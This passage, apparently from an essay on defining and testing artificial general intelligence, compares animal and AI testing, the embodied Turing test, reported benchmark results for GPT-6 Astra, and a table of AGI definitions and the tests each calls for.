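Since a mouse could not read the typed map and a language model could not smell the cheese, we could let each agent use whatever senses it has and compare the results. Burnell and colleagues take this approach to reading. Because AI systems receive text directly, whereas people see it or feel it as braille, the researchers suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it by eye.

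This works less well when the sense lets the animal solve the task without the ability being tested. If researchers hide food to test memory, a dog can find it by smell without remembering anything. The researchers then have to either mask the smell, which removes one of the dog's main strengths, or accept that the dog and the model are doing different tasks.

Motivation is also hard to equalise. A mouse searches a maze because it is hungry or wants to get out of the water. Bugaud tells language models that their only goal is to maximise reward, but models don't all respond the same way. GPT-4.1 mostly stayed still and never solved the radial arm maze. If a mouse did that, a researcher would wonder whether it was frightened or had already eaten. Burnell and colleagues similarly distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, and recommend measuring both.

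In 2023 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, proposed an "embodied Turing test" that deals with these differences by considering one species at a time. An artificial animal would have to interact with the physical world as skilfully as its living counterpart. For example, an artificial beaver might be tested on building a dam, and an artificial squirrel on jumping between trees.

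This test would measure the skills that Animal-AI leaves out. But an artificial falcon could pass the falcon's version without being able to do anything else, so passing for one species is weak evidence of generality. Passing for many species after a little practice in each body would be much stronger evidence. An agent that did so might still run entirely on a battery, because it could behave like an animal without digesting food.

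### Which tests GPT-6 Astra had taken

The AGI Society's September 2026 comparison discusses 17 proposed tests and frameworks for general intelligence. Ten need no body, and four need a machine that acts in the physical world: the coffee test, open-world robotics, driving and the Robot Scientist, which carries out laboratory experiments. The other three could involve a body or not, depending on how someone runs them: Nilsson's employment test, the Robot Student Test, in which a machine takes a university degree, and the Piaget-MacGyver Room, in which it solves problems with the objects it finds there.

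All the scores the society reports for Astra come from software tests. They include 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. For Turing's conversation test, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. It notes that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions. Some robot results, such as those on the Ember-0 tasks, came later.

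The software results are still strong evidence of generality under some definitions. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, and ARC Prize uses the number of actions to measure how much experience a system needs. This measure is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. But the results provide almost no evidence about whether Astra could make coffee.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage would take success on at least eight of their ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. A system without a body could therefore still pass if two of the tasks were physical, but not if three were.

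### The main definitions compared

| Definition or measure | What it counts | What it leaves out | Test it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten domains of thought and perception | Touch, metabolism and nearly all movement | Tasks adapted from psychologists' tests |
| Morris and colleagues | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Physical tasks, when judging generality | Comparison with skilled adults |
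| Burnell and colleagues | Ten faculties, including motor control | Metabolism, and any detail on touch and smell | A profile compared with a sample of adults |
| BIGAI | Six dimensions, including motion | Metabolism | Tasks based on child development |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Abilities nobody pays for | Comparison with human workers |
| Coffee test | Finding one's way around a kitchen and handling objects | Metabolism and most academic skills | Making coffee in a stranger's home |
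| Physical AGI | Understanding, reliable action and lasting learning | Obtaining energy | Unfamiliar physical problems, repeated later |
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | Whatever lies outside the agent's boundary | No exact test is possible |
| Chollet | Efficient learning of valued tasks | Skill that is inborn or comes from heavy practice | New tasks, with known starting knowledge and practice |
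| Gignac and Szodorai | Achieving new goals through perception and thought | Digestion, healing and familiar skills | Unfamiliar problems |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Fast learning of useful tasks, including physical ones | Tasks of no use | Time taken to exceed human performance |
| Bruiger | Survival by a self-maintaining organism | Skill in a machine that does not maintain itself | Staying alive in changing conditions |
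| Fields and Levin | Reaching goals in any space, including body chemistry | Very little | Comparison with a random search |
| Hernández-Orallo and colleagues | Success at every task up to some difficulty | Nothing in principle, since the tester chooses the tasks | Tasks ranging from trivial to extremely hard |
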